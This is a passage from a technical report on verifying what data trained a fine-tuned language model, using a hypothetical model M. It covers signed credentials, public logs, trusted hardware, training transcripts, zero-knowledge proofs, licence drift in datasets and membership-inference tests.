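*Selective disclosure* means showing some of a credential's claims and withholding the rest. The developer might show a regulator the names of its data suppliers and show customers only the licences. Deleting a line from a signed document invalidates the signature, but the issuer can instead sign a list of salted hashes, one for each claim. The holder then reveals the claims it chooses, with their salts, and the verifier checks them against the list. Barclay and colleagues propose that a model's agent decide what to show to whom, but leave the details for future work. Selective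 disclosure also makes it easy to leave out an awkward claim, so the verifier should at least be able to see how many claims are hidden.

### Credentials attached to single items

A photographer's signature is most useful if it stays attached when somebody copies the photo into a dataset. C2PA, an industry coalition whose members include Adobe and Microsoft, has a standard for this called Content Credentials. A credential is a signed record of a picture or video's origin and edits, and software can store it inside the media file.

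C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends the method to datasets and models. Existing machine learning datasets are text or binary files with no room for a credential, so the credential goes in a separate "sidecar" file. If a dataset has many files, a top-level credential can list each one as an *ingredient*, and ingredients can have their own credentials. A fine-tuned model has two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning data, so M's credential would list the existing model and the 150,000 records. The maker of the dialogue-writing model could also attach a statement to the model's output saying whether others may train on that output, which M's developer would want to know.

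The guidance also suggests using a credential to sign an SPDX file, because the version of SPDX it discusses has no built-in signature. One of the guidance's examples lists SHA-1 as the hash algorithm for a model file, a choice developers should not copy.

The benefit for M would be limited because the crawled pages are text, and a program that extracts text won't keep a sidecar file unless somebody designs it to. Anyone can also strip the credential from a photo, so a missing credential is very weak evidence of where the photo came from.

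### What the security agencies recommend

On 22 May 2025, the US signals intelligence agency announced *AI Data Security*, joint guidance from American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies (NSA, 2025). The full text, also published by the Australian cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC, 2025), recommends that organisations sign the original version of their data and that whoever changes the data later sign the new version. The agencies want trusted certificate authorities to verify the process and an append-only, signed database to record every change. If the database's certificate fails a check at the start of a training run, the developer should stop the run and audit the data.

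They also recommend signatures that can withstand quantum computers. Such computers could break the common methods, including ECDSA, which Sigstore can use, and Ed25519, which appears in Barclay and colleagues' example.

The agencies advise buyers to strongly consider requiring dataset and model providers to formally certify that their systems are free from "known compromised data". The word "known" leaves a large gap, because a provider that has never looked for compromised data can honestly sign. The agencies partly close this gap by asking providers, ideally, to describe how they filter data and show test results.

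The agencies acknowledge that web crawls have no trusted curator who could sign anything. They suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many different websites, and advise organisations that can't examine crawled data properly not to use it. This advice applies to 100,000 of M's 150,000 records. The developer can sign a statement that it downloaded these pages on 3 March, but probably none of the pages' authors have signed anything. The agencies also repeat a warning from earlier guidance that a content credential alone isn't enough to determine whether the content is "true".

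### What a public log adds

Suppose the developer signs two different records for M. The one for customers lists delivery 118, and the one for the news agency leaves it out because the developer's licence has expired. Both signatures are valid, and neither recipient has any reason to be suspicious.

A public append-only log makes it harder for a developer to give customers one record and the agency another. If both accept only records that are in the log, the developer has to enter both versions, and anyone can then see two conflicting records for the same model. The log also fixes the order of entries, so the developer can't write a record after a complaint and pretend it is older.

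The log's operator could cheat too, by showing one version to customers and another to the agency. The consistency proofs that Laurie and colleagues define show that a log has only grown since someone last checked it, but each group could receive valid proofs for its own version. To catch this, the two groups have to compare the roots they have received, or rely on independent witnesses to compare them.

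Sigstore's log also helps a company detect misuse of its name. A rogue insider can still sign a model as the company, but the log makes the signature public, so the company can find it if someone there is looking. This is weaker than the claim in Sigstore's announcement that the log ensures a rogue insider can't release models as if the company had signed them.

A log doesn't make the records entered in it more accurate or complete. If the developer leaves a folder of forum posts out of M's record, the log will omit them too. If "Data Ethically Sourced: YES" was false when the university signed it, the log preserves a false statement with a reliable date. This has some value, because the university can't later deny having made the claim.

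### A blockchain for data BoMs

*Blockchain-Enabled Accountability in Data Supply Chain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a prototype that stores data BoMs on a blockchain, a log that many computers maintain together under rules for agreeing on one version. The datasets remain with their owners, while the blockchain holds the identifier, licence, summary and history of each dataset version. Programs on the blockchain, called *smart contracts*, control who may add or read a record.

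In this design, a producer registers an identity and enters a record for a dataset. A customer finds the record, contacts the producer for access and takes part of the data. The system registers that part as a new version. If the customer finds an error, the producer corrects it, and another version is recorded on the blockchain with an explanation.

Liu and colleagues measured the speed on a local test network that they had set up to resemble Ethereum, a large public blockchain:

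| Operation | Throughput | Typical response time |
|---|---|---|
| Create a record | 6.5 per second at first, then about 1 | 100–200 milliseconds |
| Retrieve a record | About 27 per second | Under 100 milliseconds |

At one entry per second, recording each of M's 150,000 records separately would take almost 42 hours. A single entry for the whole dataset would take about a second, so the speed is adequate as long as the developer stores only a root and keeps the individual hashes elsewhere. Liu and colleagues attribute the low throughput to the fixed space in each block and the size of the records, which include licences and histories. They report no costs, although writers to a public blockchain normally pay for each entry. Their test was local, so it also avoided the delay while computers around the world agree on an entry.

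A blockchain makes most sense when several organisations need to write to the same log and none will let another run it. Rival news agencies and AI companies might be in that position. But the case study by Liu and colleagues is about a single research institute that buys data, processes them and publishes the results. An institute that already decides who may write to the log can run an ordinary signed one and ask a few outsiders to keep copies of the log's roots.

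Even competing organisations can often share a plain log. Sigstore runs a public one, and according to Sigstore, several of the main distribution sites for open-source software, including PyPI and Maven Central, have adopted its signed attestations. The latest version of the log, Rekor v2, is cheaper to run and easier to maintain. An entry in such a log would give M's developer nearly everything a blockchain would, provided that outside witnesses watch the operator.

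Deleting material is difficult in both an append-only database and a public log. *AI Data Security* recommends an append-only database but concedes that organisations may need to delete old material from it. A developer that writes a person's name into a public log can't remove it. The developer should therefore publish only the root of a salted hash tree and keep the record itself somewhere it can be edited.

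## Showing that the listed data produced the model

Suppose M's record lists the three sources, the root of a hash tree identifies the 150,000 records, and one signature covers the record, the data and the file that holds M. A customer who checks all of this and finds no mismatch still has no evidence that these data produced M. The developer could have fine-tuned M on a folder of forum posts, then signed the result together with the 150,000 records.

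TAIBOM can record a signed claim that certain data, code and settings produced certain weights, but the developer would sign that claim itself. The customer can't verify it by training M again and comparing hashes, because processors round and order their calculations slightly differently from run to run, which normally changes the weights a little.

The evidence therefore has to come from the training itself. Researchers have tried four ways to get it: letting somebody else run the training, running it on hardware that reports which code it executes, keeping intermediate versions of the model for an auditor, and attaching a mathematical proof to each step.

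### A platform that runs the training

Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, describe a platform, built at Ghent University, that trains a model on the developer's behalf and writes the bill of materials itself. A job has five steps:

1. The developer uploads a dataset, a starting model and settings such as the number of passes over the data. It can't upload a program or log in to the machine.
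2. A worker computer downloads these files and runs a fixed training program in a container, which is a closed-off software environment.
3. The worker notes the settings, the software versions and the computing resources used.
4. After the training, it hashes the inputs and outputs, writes the hashes into an in-toto link file and signs it.
5. It generates a CycloneDX record of the model, signs that as well and uploads everything to storage.

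In-toto is an open framework for producing a signed attestation of each step in a supply chain. A link file lists the *materials* that went into a step and the *products* that came out. For M, the materials would include the existing model and the 150,000 records, and the products would include M. A customer can have the platform check the signatures, or submit a single file to see whether its hash matches the one in the link file.

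The attestation is useful because the platform bans user programs. Otherwise, a developer's script could train the model on a dataset fetched from the internet instead of the uploaded one, and the platform would sign the hashes of files that nobody used.

Making the record takes very little time. On a machine with a consumer graphics card, it took about 0.4 seconds, whether the training had taken 13 seconds or 231. M would need longer because its files are much larger, but the time would still be trivial compared with the training.

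Vandendriessche and colleagues report that the platform reliably detects unauthorised changes to all the files, as any system with signed hashes can. Attacks on the platform itself are harder to stop. Somebody who broke out of the container or stole the signing key could produce false records, and the prototype signs everything with a single key pair. The platform bans user programs, but a model file in the Keras format can contain hidden code that runs when the worker opens it. The platform loads such files in a safe mode, but the researchers concede that this may not always be enough.

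M couldn't use the platform as it stands, because it supports only classification and regression on tables and images, using Google's TensorFlow software. Its operators would have to vet a program for fine-tuning language models before adding it. The customer also has to trust the operator instead of the developer, which is an improvement if the operator has no stake in the result. The paper suggests that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service, but a large AI company seems unlikely to send its data and best models to the operator.

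### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment shifts the customer's trust to the maker of the processor. When a program starts in the protected area, the processor hashes the program's code. The program can request a signed statement containing this hash and a small amount of data chosen by the program, such as the hashes of a dataset and a model. The manufacturer certifies the signing key, which is stored in the hardware. A customer who knows what the program does can conclude that it turned this dataset into this model, even if the owner of the computer is dishonest.

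*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) uses Intel's SGX, which protects a single program. That program loads a dataset, trains a model on it and returns the model with a signed statement that covers the dataset, the model's architecture, the training settings and the model. The program hashes the data as it reads them into protected memory. If it hashed the file on disk and opened it again later for training, the computer's owner could swap the file in between.

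Other Laminator programs measure properties of a dataset, such as the proportion of women, without revealing the records. M's developer could use one to attest that 40,000 of the records carry the news agency's label.

The customer's software accepts only programs on an approved list, so somebody has to read each program before adding it. The processor would still sign its statement if a program skipped half the dataset without reporting it. The test models were also small, with between about 12,000 and 15 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and ran on an ordinary processor. A language model like M would typically have billions of parameters.

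*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) covers more of the process. The system comes from Intel Labs and uses TDX, a newer Intel technology that protects a whole virtual machine. A helper program hashes everything that enters or leaves each step, and at the end of the step signs the hashes together with the settings and the hardware's report. Each signed statement also includes the hashes of the earlier statements about the step's inputs, so the statements for M's deduplication, merge and fine-tuning would form a chain. Atlas stores the statements in a log adapted from Sigstore's. In preliminary tests, which included fine-tuning BERT, an older language model, Atlas added less than 8% to the training time.

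AICert, from the company Mithril Security, uses a TPM, a security chip that stores hashes of the software a computer loads as it starts. According to Vandendriessche and colleagues, AICert binds the training settings, dataset hashes and finished weights to those startup hashes. This method gives only a coarse view of what happens once the computer is running.

| System | What the hardware measures | What the statement ties together | Main obstacle for M |
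|---|---|---|---|
| Laminator | One program and its files | Dataset, architecture, settings, model | Tests on small models only |
| Atlas | A virtual machine | Inputs and outputs of each step, plus earlier statements | Weak support for graphics processors |
| AICert | The software loaded at start-up | Settings, dataset hashes, weights | Only its predefined fine-tuning container |

AICert is the closest fit, because its container holds Axolotl, a tool for fine-tuning language models. Graphics processors are a problem for Atlas, since M's training would run almost entirely on them. If the protected area ends at the main processor, a protected program could send the right data to a graphics processor and receive weights unrelated to that data. Spoczynski and colleagues expect graphics processors with their own protected areas to close this gap.

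Researchers have shown physical attacks that defeat the protection in such processors, and the makers answer that they did not design it to withstand an attacker with physical access. This answer may satisfy a company that rents a computer and worries about its owner, but it is less reassuring for M's customer, because the developer has a reason to cheat and may have the computer in its own building. Renting from a cloud provider would help, provided that the provider and the developer don't collude.

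### Training transcripts

Developers routinely save *checkpoints*, copies of the model at a given moment, during long training runs. Researchers first used these to establish who had trained a model, which they called "proof of learning". Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, used the same idea to check what data a model was trained on, and called this task *proof of training data*. This is harder than proof of learning, because a developer hiding its data may be willing to use more computing power on a forgery than the original training took.

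In their protocol, the developer commits to the data before training:

1. It hashes every record, joins the hashes, adds a random number *r* of its choice and hashes the result to get a seed *s*.
2. A public random number generator turns *s* into the model's starting weights and the order of the records.
3. The developer trains the model and saves checkpoints at regular intervals.
4. It gives an auditor the *transcript*, which consists of the data, the code, the settings and the checkpoints.

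```
s = H( H(record 1) ‖ H(record 2) ‖ ... ‖ H(last record) ‖ r )
```

Without the seed, a developer could invent records, or rearrange real ones, so that training on them pushed the weights towards a model it had already made from other data. The seed makes any change to a record, even to one comma, reshuffle the whole dataset. The developer therefore can't predict when in training a record will be used, so it can't tailor the record to the weights at that point.

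The auditor recomputes the seed and then looks for traces of the data in the checkpoints. Models predict text slightly better when they have just trained on it. If *loss* is a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, the auditor can calculate:

```
memorisation = average loss on unused text − loss on this record
```

In an honest transcript, this value jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the record, then gradually fades. Choi and colleagues found this pattern in a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and in Pythia, a family of open models, where it was clearer in larger models, up to a billion parameters. Testing 1% of the records was enough to show the pattern, and they estimated that these tests took 1.3% as much compute as training.

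If a stretch of the training looks suspicious, the auditor reruns it from one checkpoint to the next and compares the resulting weights with those saved at the second checkpoint. This takes extra computation, and the auditor has to allow for small differences.

Choi and colleagues then simulated four kinds of forgery on GPT-2:

| Forgery | What the auditor sees |
|---|---|
| Joining two separate training runs | The weights jump at the join, and later checkpoints show no memory of earlier data |
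| Hiding the jump with averages of two checkpoints | The invented checkpoints show no memory of their own data |
| Leaving out declared records | Too few of the declared records show a jump in memorisation |
| Adding undeclared records | Memorisation looks normal, but the weights move further than expected and repeating the stretch gives a different result |

A bill of materials depends mostly on the fourth test, since the developer who hides a folder of forum posts is adding undeclared records. The auditor can't test whether the model remembers posts that the auditor has never seen. In the experiments, adding 5% of text from a different source to one of the 18 stretches left a visible mark in the weights. But a developer can suppress this mark by dropping the same number of declared records, and the auditor would miss a modest addition to only a few stretches. According to the paper, the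 method can't yet detect copyright violations or hidden backdoors, which may need only a small amount of data.

M is harder to test this way. Each stretch between checkpoints in the GPT-2 experiment covered nearly 500 million tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. M's entire dataset is 612 MB, or perhaps 150 million tokens, so the developer would have to save checkpoints far more often. The main experiments also trained models from scratch, so it is unclear how sensitive the tests would be in a short fine-tuning run. M's starting weights come from the existing model rather than a seed, but a hash published by that model's maker would fix them just as firmly.

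The protocol doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where much of the data is generated during training and so can't be hashed beforehand. The auditor also needs hardware similar to the developer's and access to all the data and weights.

Later work has tried to make the repeated training cheaper and more exact. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews several such systems. Some remove the random differences between processors, so that two honest runs match exactly and any deviation is suspicious. In others, several companies run the same training and a referee settles disagreements, which works as long as at least one company is honest. M's developer would have to share the licensed articles with all of these companies.

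One recent system combines transcripts with trusted hardware. The developer commits to intermediate results during fine-tuning, and trusted hardware later recomputes a sample of them. This increased training time by 11% to 36% across the models tested. For a model with 14 billion parameters, the system stored 179 to 304 GB per 2,048 records. If M were that large, one pass over its dataset would require 13 to 22 TB of storage.

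Checking a random sample of training steps is likely to catch widespread forgery but can easily miss a few forged steps. If the developer forged a share *f* of the steps and the auditor checks *n* of them at random, the chance of missing the forgery is about (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If M's training took 1,500 steps and the auditor checks 50, that chance is about 0.5% when the developer forged 150 steps and about 90% when it forged three.

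### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets the developer convince a customer that a calculation is correct without showing the numbers in it. *ZKBoost* (2026), which does this for a method based on decision trees, clearly defines a proof of training. The developer commits to a dataset and a model, then proves that running the agreed training program on the dataset yields the model. An honest developer can always produce such a proof, and a developer who doesn't know a suitable dataset has practically no chance. The proof reveals nothing about the data or the model beyond the commitments, so M's customer wouldn't need to see the licensed articles.

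The developer first has to express training as arithmetic on whole numbers of limited size, since proof systems don't work directly with the rounded decimals that AI hardware uses. Most of this arithmetic is multiplying tables of numbers. A method called *sumcheck* checks these multiplications by replacing one enormous sum with a short series of random questions, and a wrong result has a negligible chance of passing them all. For functions that are hard to express as arithmetic, a public table lists inputs and their outputs, and the developer proves that every pair it used is in the table. For every training step, the proof must cover the model's prediction, the calculation of how each weight contributed to the error, and the update to the weights.

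*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kaizen, a system for networks with many layers. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) moved to large language models by proving only low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. The table below shows the progress. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compiled the figures for the first two systems.

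| System | What it trained | Proving time |
|---|---|---|
| An early system from 2023 | Logistic regression, about 1,000 parameters | 600 seconds, plus 3,690 for the commitments |
| Kaizen, 2024 | An image classifier, 10.1 million parameters | 882 seconds per step |
| zkLoRA, 2025 | Small additions to models with 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds per step of one record, plus 156 to 554 for the commitments |
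| zkLoRA as Xia and colleagues measured it, 2026 | Additions to models with 7 and 13 billion parameters | 253 and 327 seconds per step at 2,048 tokens |

The jump from 10 million to 13 billion parameters is smaller than it looks because zkLoRA's training changes only the small additions, although the calculation runs through the whole model. None of these systems has proved the full training of a large language model, and Liang and colleagues call doing so prohibitively expensive.

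M's 150,000 records average about 1,000 tokens each. For a model with 7 billion parameters, Xia and colleagues measured proving times of 76 seconds per step at 512 tokens and 253 seconds at 2,048. At those rates, proving one pass over M's dataset, one record at a time, would take between 132 and 439 days on one graphics processor. The developer could divide the work among a hundred processors, since each proof covers a separate step, but would pay far more for the proof than for the training.

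Checking the proofs also takes the customer time. Liao and colleagues reported less than four seconds per step, whereas Xia and colleagues, one of whom also worked on zkLoRA, measured 18 to 40 seconds at those two lengths. At that rate, checking M would take one to two months. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* avoids this by merging the proofs for 10,000 steps into one that a laptop checks in 132 milliseconds. It also reports that proving a step takes only 17 to 31 seconds, but Xia and colleagues list its model size as not reported, so the speeds are hard to compare.

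After a developer has proved how a model was trained, auditors can use that proof to check other facts about the data or the model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the developer first proves that the committed data produced the committed model. Auditors can then request a calculation on either one, with a proof that the result is correct. The news agency could ask whether a particular article is among the committed records. Because of the first proof, the answer would apply to the data actually used in training, which an ordinary Merkle proof does not guarantee.

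The name "proof of training" can be misleading. *zkLLMPoT* uses it for a proof that a committed model reaches a certain score on texts chosen by an auditor. The proof takes only 131 seconds for the parts covered in a model with 13 billion parameters, because it leaves out the training. Liang and colleagues explain this clearly, but a customer who saw only the label in an AIBOM could easily assume that the proof covered the data.

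Prototype code can also prove less than intended. Xia and colleagues adapted a version of zkLLM, a program for proving a model's outputs, in which changing the weights alone didn't make the check fail. Anyone relying on such a proof needs an expert to confirm that the code connects the proof to the right data and weights.

For M in late 2026, trusted hardware in a rented data centre seems the most practical choice. A zero-knowledge proof makes sense mainly when nobody else may see the data, the customer won't trust a chip maker, and the result is worth months of computing. An auditor with a transcript is a reasonable alternative for a developer that would rather trust one outsider than buy special hardware.

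### The data behind the base model

Suppose the developer has a flawless zero-knowledge proof that M was produced by fine-tuning the existing model, usually called the *base model*, on the 150,000 records. The base model is an input to this calculation, just like the records. The proof is still valid if the base model's maker trained it on pirated books or on the news agency's entire archive.

The same holds for the other three methods. AIBoMGen hashes the base model as one of the materials, a trusted processor can attest that a program loaded it, and an auditor can begin a transcript with it. zkLoRA leaves the base model's weights unchanged, so everything the base model learned earlier is still in the file. A large base model may have been trained on ten trillion tokens, and M's 150 million would be 0.0015% of that.

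A dishonest developer can exploit this gap. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would supply training data, warns that a developer could train first on privately scraped data and then on the trust's data. M's developer could fine-tune the existing model on the forum posts, call the result a new base model and start the proven run from there. The customer can prevent this by insisting on a base model whose hash an independent maker published earlier, but that doesn't help with data the independent maker has kept secret.

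Closing the gap completely requires evidence that goes back to random starting weights. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* proposes that the developer hand over checkpoints for this purpose. Atlas could link M's attestation to one from the base model's maker, if one existed. Among existing models, Pythia comes fairly close, because its makers published the data, the checkpoints and the exact order of the records. When Choi and colleagues tested 10% of those data, they found the expected pattern of memorisation. This is statistical evidence for models of up to a billion parameters, which is well short of a proof but much more than is available for most commercial models.

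In M's record, the developer should attach the proof to the fine-tuning step rather than to the model as a whole. A separate entry would still list the base model's training data as a known unknown. Otherwise, a customer who sees "training verified" next to M's name will probably think the verification covers everything M learned from.

### Proven bytes of unknown origin

A proof also starts from the bytes that the developer committed to. If the developer labels 500 forum posts as licensed news articles before computing the hashes, the training still uses the committed records, and every check described so far passes.

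Duddu and colleagues recognise this and leave provenance to certificates from outside parties, because a program can't compute it from the data. In *ZKPROV*, an authority certifies a dataset and signs its description before the developer fine-tunes a model on it. The proof connects the model's answers to the certified dataset, but the claim about where the data came from depends entirely on the authority's signature.

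The agency could be that authority for the news articles. It would publish a commitment to the 40,000 articles it delivered. The proof would check that every record labelled as licensed is on the agency's list, so the 500 forum posts would fail.

The origin of the 10,000 dialogues is easier to verify because a model wrote them. Laminator has a program that runs a model in a protected area and signs the hashes of the input, the model and the output. If the dialogue-writing model had run this way, a customer could confirm which model wrote each dialogue without relying on the developer's label.

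The 100,000 web pages are the hardest to verify. A crawler running in a protected area could attest that certain bytes arrived from a certain address on 3 March, but not who wrote them.

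## Missing and false entries, and how they are found

No program can check that "licensed news articles" is the right description of a folder, because somebody typed that label or a tool copied it from a web page. M's record could go wrong in five ways:

| Fault | Example | How it happens by mistake | What the publisher may gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing source | No entry for a folder of forum posts | Someone adds data late and forgets the record | No licence fee, fewer complaints |
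| Wrong description | The AI-written dialogues appear as human-written | Someone guesses from a file name | A higher price, or cover for breaking the dialogue-writing model's terms |
| Lost lineage | A copy on another site names only the uploader | The uploader copies the files without the documentation | Credit for other people's work |
| Replaced licence | The merged dataset carries one permissive licence | The site's form has room for only one | More users |
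| Blank field | No date for the crawl | Nobody remembers | Less work, or secrecy |

Auditors usually see the fault but not the reason for it. Lost lineage and blank fields seem to result mostly from carelessness. Leaving out a source is probably the most effective way to hide it, because readers can check a false entry but have no reason to look for a missing one.

### Licences that become looser

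The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, published its first licence audit in 2023. It covered 1,858 text datasets in 44 collections and described datasets listed on hosting sites under more permissive terms than their creators intended.

The group's later audit covered 3,916 datasets (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*). The researchers traced each dataset by hand through papers, websites and code repositories, and compared its own licence with the terms of its sources.

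| | Text | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets with a non-commercial licence | 25% | 33% | 32% |
| Content with a non-commercial restriction on at least one source | 99.8% | 78% | 99% |
| Content whose licence is inconsistent with its sources' terms | 79% | 55% | 65% |
| Datasets with no documented licence | 19% | 14% | 36% |

The abstract summarises the second row as "over 80%", which is slightly too high for speech. The row's figures also make restrictions look more widespread than they are, because a dataset seems to count in full if even one of its sources is restricted. For text, the restriction often comes from a model maker such as OpenAI, whose terms forbid using its models' output to build competing models. That is narrower than a ban on all commercial use, and Longpre and colleagues leave open whether such terms are enforceable. The third row matters most for a bill of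 materials, because a developer who copied these datasets' licences into a record would mislead customers about more than half of the content.

Even a correct licence label may not be enough, because the MIT, Apache and BSD licences allow almost any use only if the licence text and copyright notice stay with the files. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 2.3% of 1,015 datasets and 3.2% of 4,077 models with these labels had both, compared with 74.2% of the applications built on them. Of the models trained on datasets that included both, 27.59% kept the notice.

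Jewitt and colleagues warn that reuse without these files may fall outside the licence. The risk seems small when the uploader who chose the label owns the data, since they evidently wanted others to use it, but it is more serious when they don't. *Dynaword* (2025) adds that some publishers' licences cover only a dataset's packaging, metadata and annotations, not its texts. A record that lists such a licence without explanation is accurate but misleading.

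Licences also tend to drift from restrictive to permissive as people build on each other's models, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models on Hugging Face. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application dropped restrictive clauses. Random mistakes would presumably make some licences stricter too, so convenience seems to play a part. The changes need not be deliberate, since a hurried uploader who picks the most common licence from a menu would produce the same pattern.

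### Blank fields

*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025; first published in 2023) examined the download pages of 100 popular datasets on four sites. Of these pages, 95% described tasks for which people had used the data, but only 53% described how the creators had collected the data, and only 19% gave the time of collection. None explained what happened to older versions.

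Rondina and colleagues found that creators mostly supplied information when the site had a field for it. All 50 datasets from OpenML and the UCI repository had licence information, compared with 48% of those from Hugging Face. This is a good argument for standard fields, although making them compulsory can also lead people to enter anything the form will accept.

More recent figures depend heavily on which models researchers count. *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025) reports that over 31% of the models available in March 2025 had no model card. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 99.6% of the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026 had one, but that the cards' quality was very uneven.

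Training data are especially poorly documented. Jewitt and colleagues started with 152,246 models that had at least one "like" or were ancestors of such a model. They could link only 39,942 of them, about 26%, to a dataset, even when they counted datasets declared by a model's ancestors. The model pages contained 12,514 different dataset names, and the researchers couldn't match 2,321 of these to any dataset.

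### Records written by generators

Few developers write an AIBOM by hand, so several groups have built programs that generate one from a model's web page. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran OWASP's generator on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The generator writes a CycloneDX file and scores its completeness out of 100. The average score was 54.31 and the highest was 68.7.

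| Field | Share of records that have it |
|---|---|
| Fields that the format requires | 100% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Description of any kind | 99.99% |
| Description that is more than a placeholder | 0.22% |

The generator may have caused some of the gaps. None of the records had an entry for intended use, a standard heading in model cards, so the generator probably failed to extract it from at least some pages. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's limitations may affect which fields appear.

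The score is also a poor guide to missing sources because it counts filled fields. If M's page named only the web crawl, the generator would mark the dataset field as present, as it would if the page named all three. ALOHA, an older generator, also works from model cards. Its makers tested it on 312 models and, according to Erfan and colleagues, had trouble with incomplete and unstandardised cards.

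*AIGen*, by Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues (2026), uses more than the model's page. It copies settings and results directly from MLflow, a program that logs training runs, uses a language model to summarise training scripts and README files, and then writes an SPDX 3.0 record. In a trial on eight open-source projects, it filled in 124 fields. The researchers rated 59% of them perfect and 32% good, which leaves about 11 fields with large gaps or factual errors. The values copied from MLflow were reliable, but the language model sometimes invented content in the descriptive fields.

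An invented sentence is worse than a blank because it looks like information. But a program that analyzes the training script might also detect omissions, such as a folder of forum posts that the script loads but the README doesn't list. Pepe and colleagues did not test for this, but it would be a useful feature.

SBOM generators can also produce different lists for the same program. A tool that reads the programmer's list of requested libraries can miss one that somebody copied in by hand, while a tool that inspects the files on the computer can miss one that the program downloads only when it runs. The tools may also write the same library's name differently. Running two AIBOM generators on M and comparing the results would be an easy way to find mistakes, but if both read the same model page, both would repeat its errors.

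### Comparing a record with earlier data

The news agency has its own record of delivery 118. If it sent 40,000 articles and M's record lists 40,500 from that delivery, one of the two records is wrong. The same check works between datasets if somebody has the earlier ones.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, did this for datasets of problems with checkable answers, which developers use in reinforcement learning:

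1. They hashed every question and went through the datasets in order of release, noting where each question first appeared.
2. For questions without an exact match, they searched for ones with a similar meaning, and a person checked each proposed match.
3. If more than 1% remained unexplained, they looked for datasets missing from their collection and repeated the search.

They traced over 99.7% of 1.45 million items to 20 original sources. They also found 36,148 items that closely matched questions in mathematics tests, sometimes with only the formatting changed. Li and colleagues, who worked mainly from documentation, found that test questions had leaked into 19 of their 83 datasets. Leaving these leaks out of the record can benefit a publisher, even if nobody planned it, because the leaked questions inflate the model's test scores.

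Finding the same question in an older dataset doesn't prove that the newer one copied it, because both may have taken it from a textbook. The method also can't trace text to a private source that the researchers don't have, so it works much better for public mathematics problems than for M's forum posts.

### An audit from the inside

If a developer swaps 500 licensed articles for forum posts, the total stays at 40,000 and still matches the agency's count. An auditor with access to the data can draw a random sample of the records labelled as licensed news and compare it with the agency's archive. The posts make up 1.25% of these records, so a sample of about 240 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Without using the labels, the auditor would need to sample about 900 of all 150,000 records for the same chance.

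An auditor who samples the data can find a false label but not a missing folder, because the sample comes only from the data the developer hands over. To find an undeclared source, the auditor would have to look at training scripts, storage logs and invoices, or rely on evidence from the training itself, such as an attestation from trusted hardware. Outsiders with access only to the finished model have to use statistics.

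### Testing for one document

Researchers use a *membership inference* test to try to determine whether a developer trained a model on a particular text. Like the memorisation check on training transcripts, most versions measure how well the model predicts the text. But a model also predicts simple or common text well without training on it, so researchers need comparable texts that they know the developer didn't use.

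Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, set up such a comparison with OLMo 2, an open language model with a billion parameters. They reran an official training stage of 50 billion tokens and replaced about 0.2% of the data slots with their own documents. They drew these from 7,814 pairs matched for subject, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin to choose which document of each pair to include. The control was the official model, which was trained on the same data in the same order apart from the replacements.

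Training once on a document that was new to the model raised the probability of each of its tokens by about 2% on average. The effect was in the expected direction in 85.4% of the pairs. But documents varied so much that a test calibrated to flag 1% of unused documents caught only 3.8% of the used ones. Adjusting for the noise in each document raised this to 8.8%. Both detection rates assume that the tester has the control model, which an outsider normally would not have.

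At the first of these rates, a publisher testing 100,000 articles, of which a developer had used 200, would correctly flag about eight and wrongly flag about 1,000.

Some kinds of text are easier to detect. With a separate threshold for each subject, the test caught 52% of posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For scientific papers, detection also rose with the number of copies, from 6% with one to 41% with four and 79% with eight. These rates are rough because each level had only about 100 pairs.

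Without another model for comparison, the tests did little better than chance. Researchers often report a test's accuracy as an AUC, the probability that a text used in training scores higher than an unused one, so 0.5 is chance. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the best test without a comparison model reached 0.566. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tried 18 methods on larger and smaller versions of the same model, and the best averaged 0.68. They matched the used and unused texts for vocabulary and, where possible, date and quality, but not for difficulty. When they deliberately used less well-matched texts, the AUC changed by as much as 0.42. Older studies that compared texts from before and after a cut-off date probably measured differences in date as much as whether a text was used in training.

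One response to such criticism is to select a set of likely training texts while limiting the share of false identifications in it, as *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes. This guarantee is more honest, but it doesn't add evidence. When Banaei and colleagues applied a related limit of 5%, their basic test identified no documents.

### Testing for a whole collection

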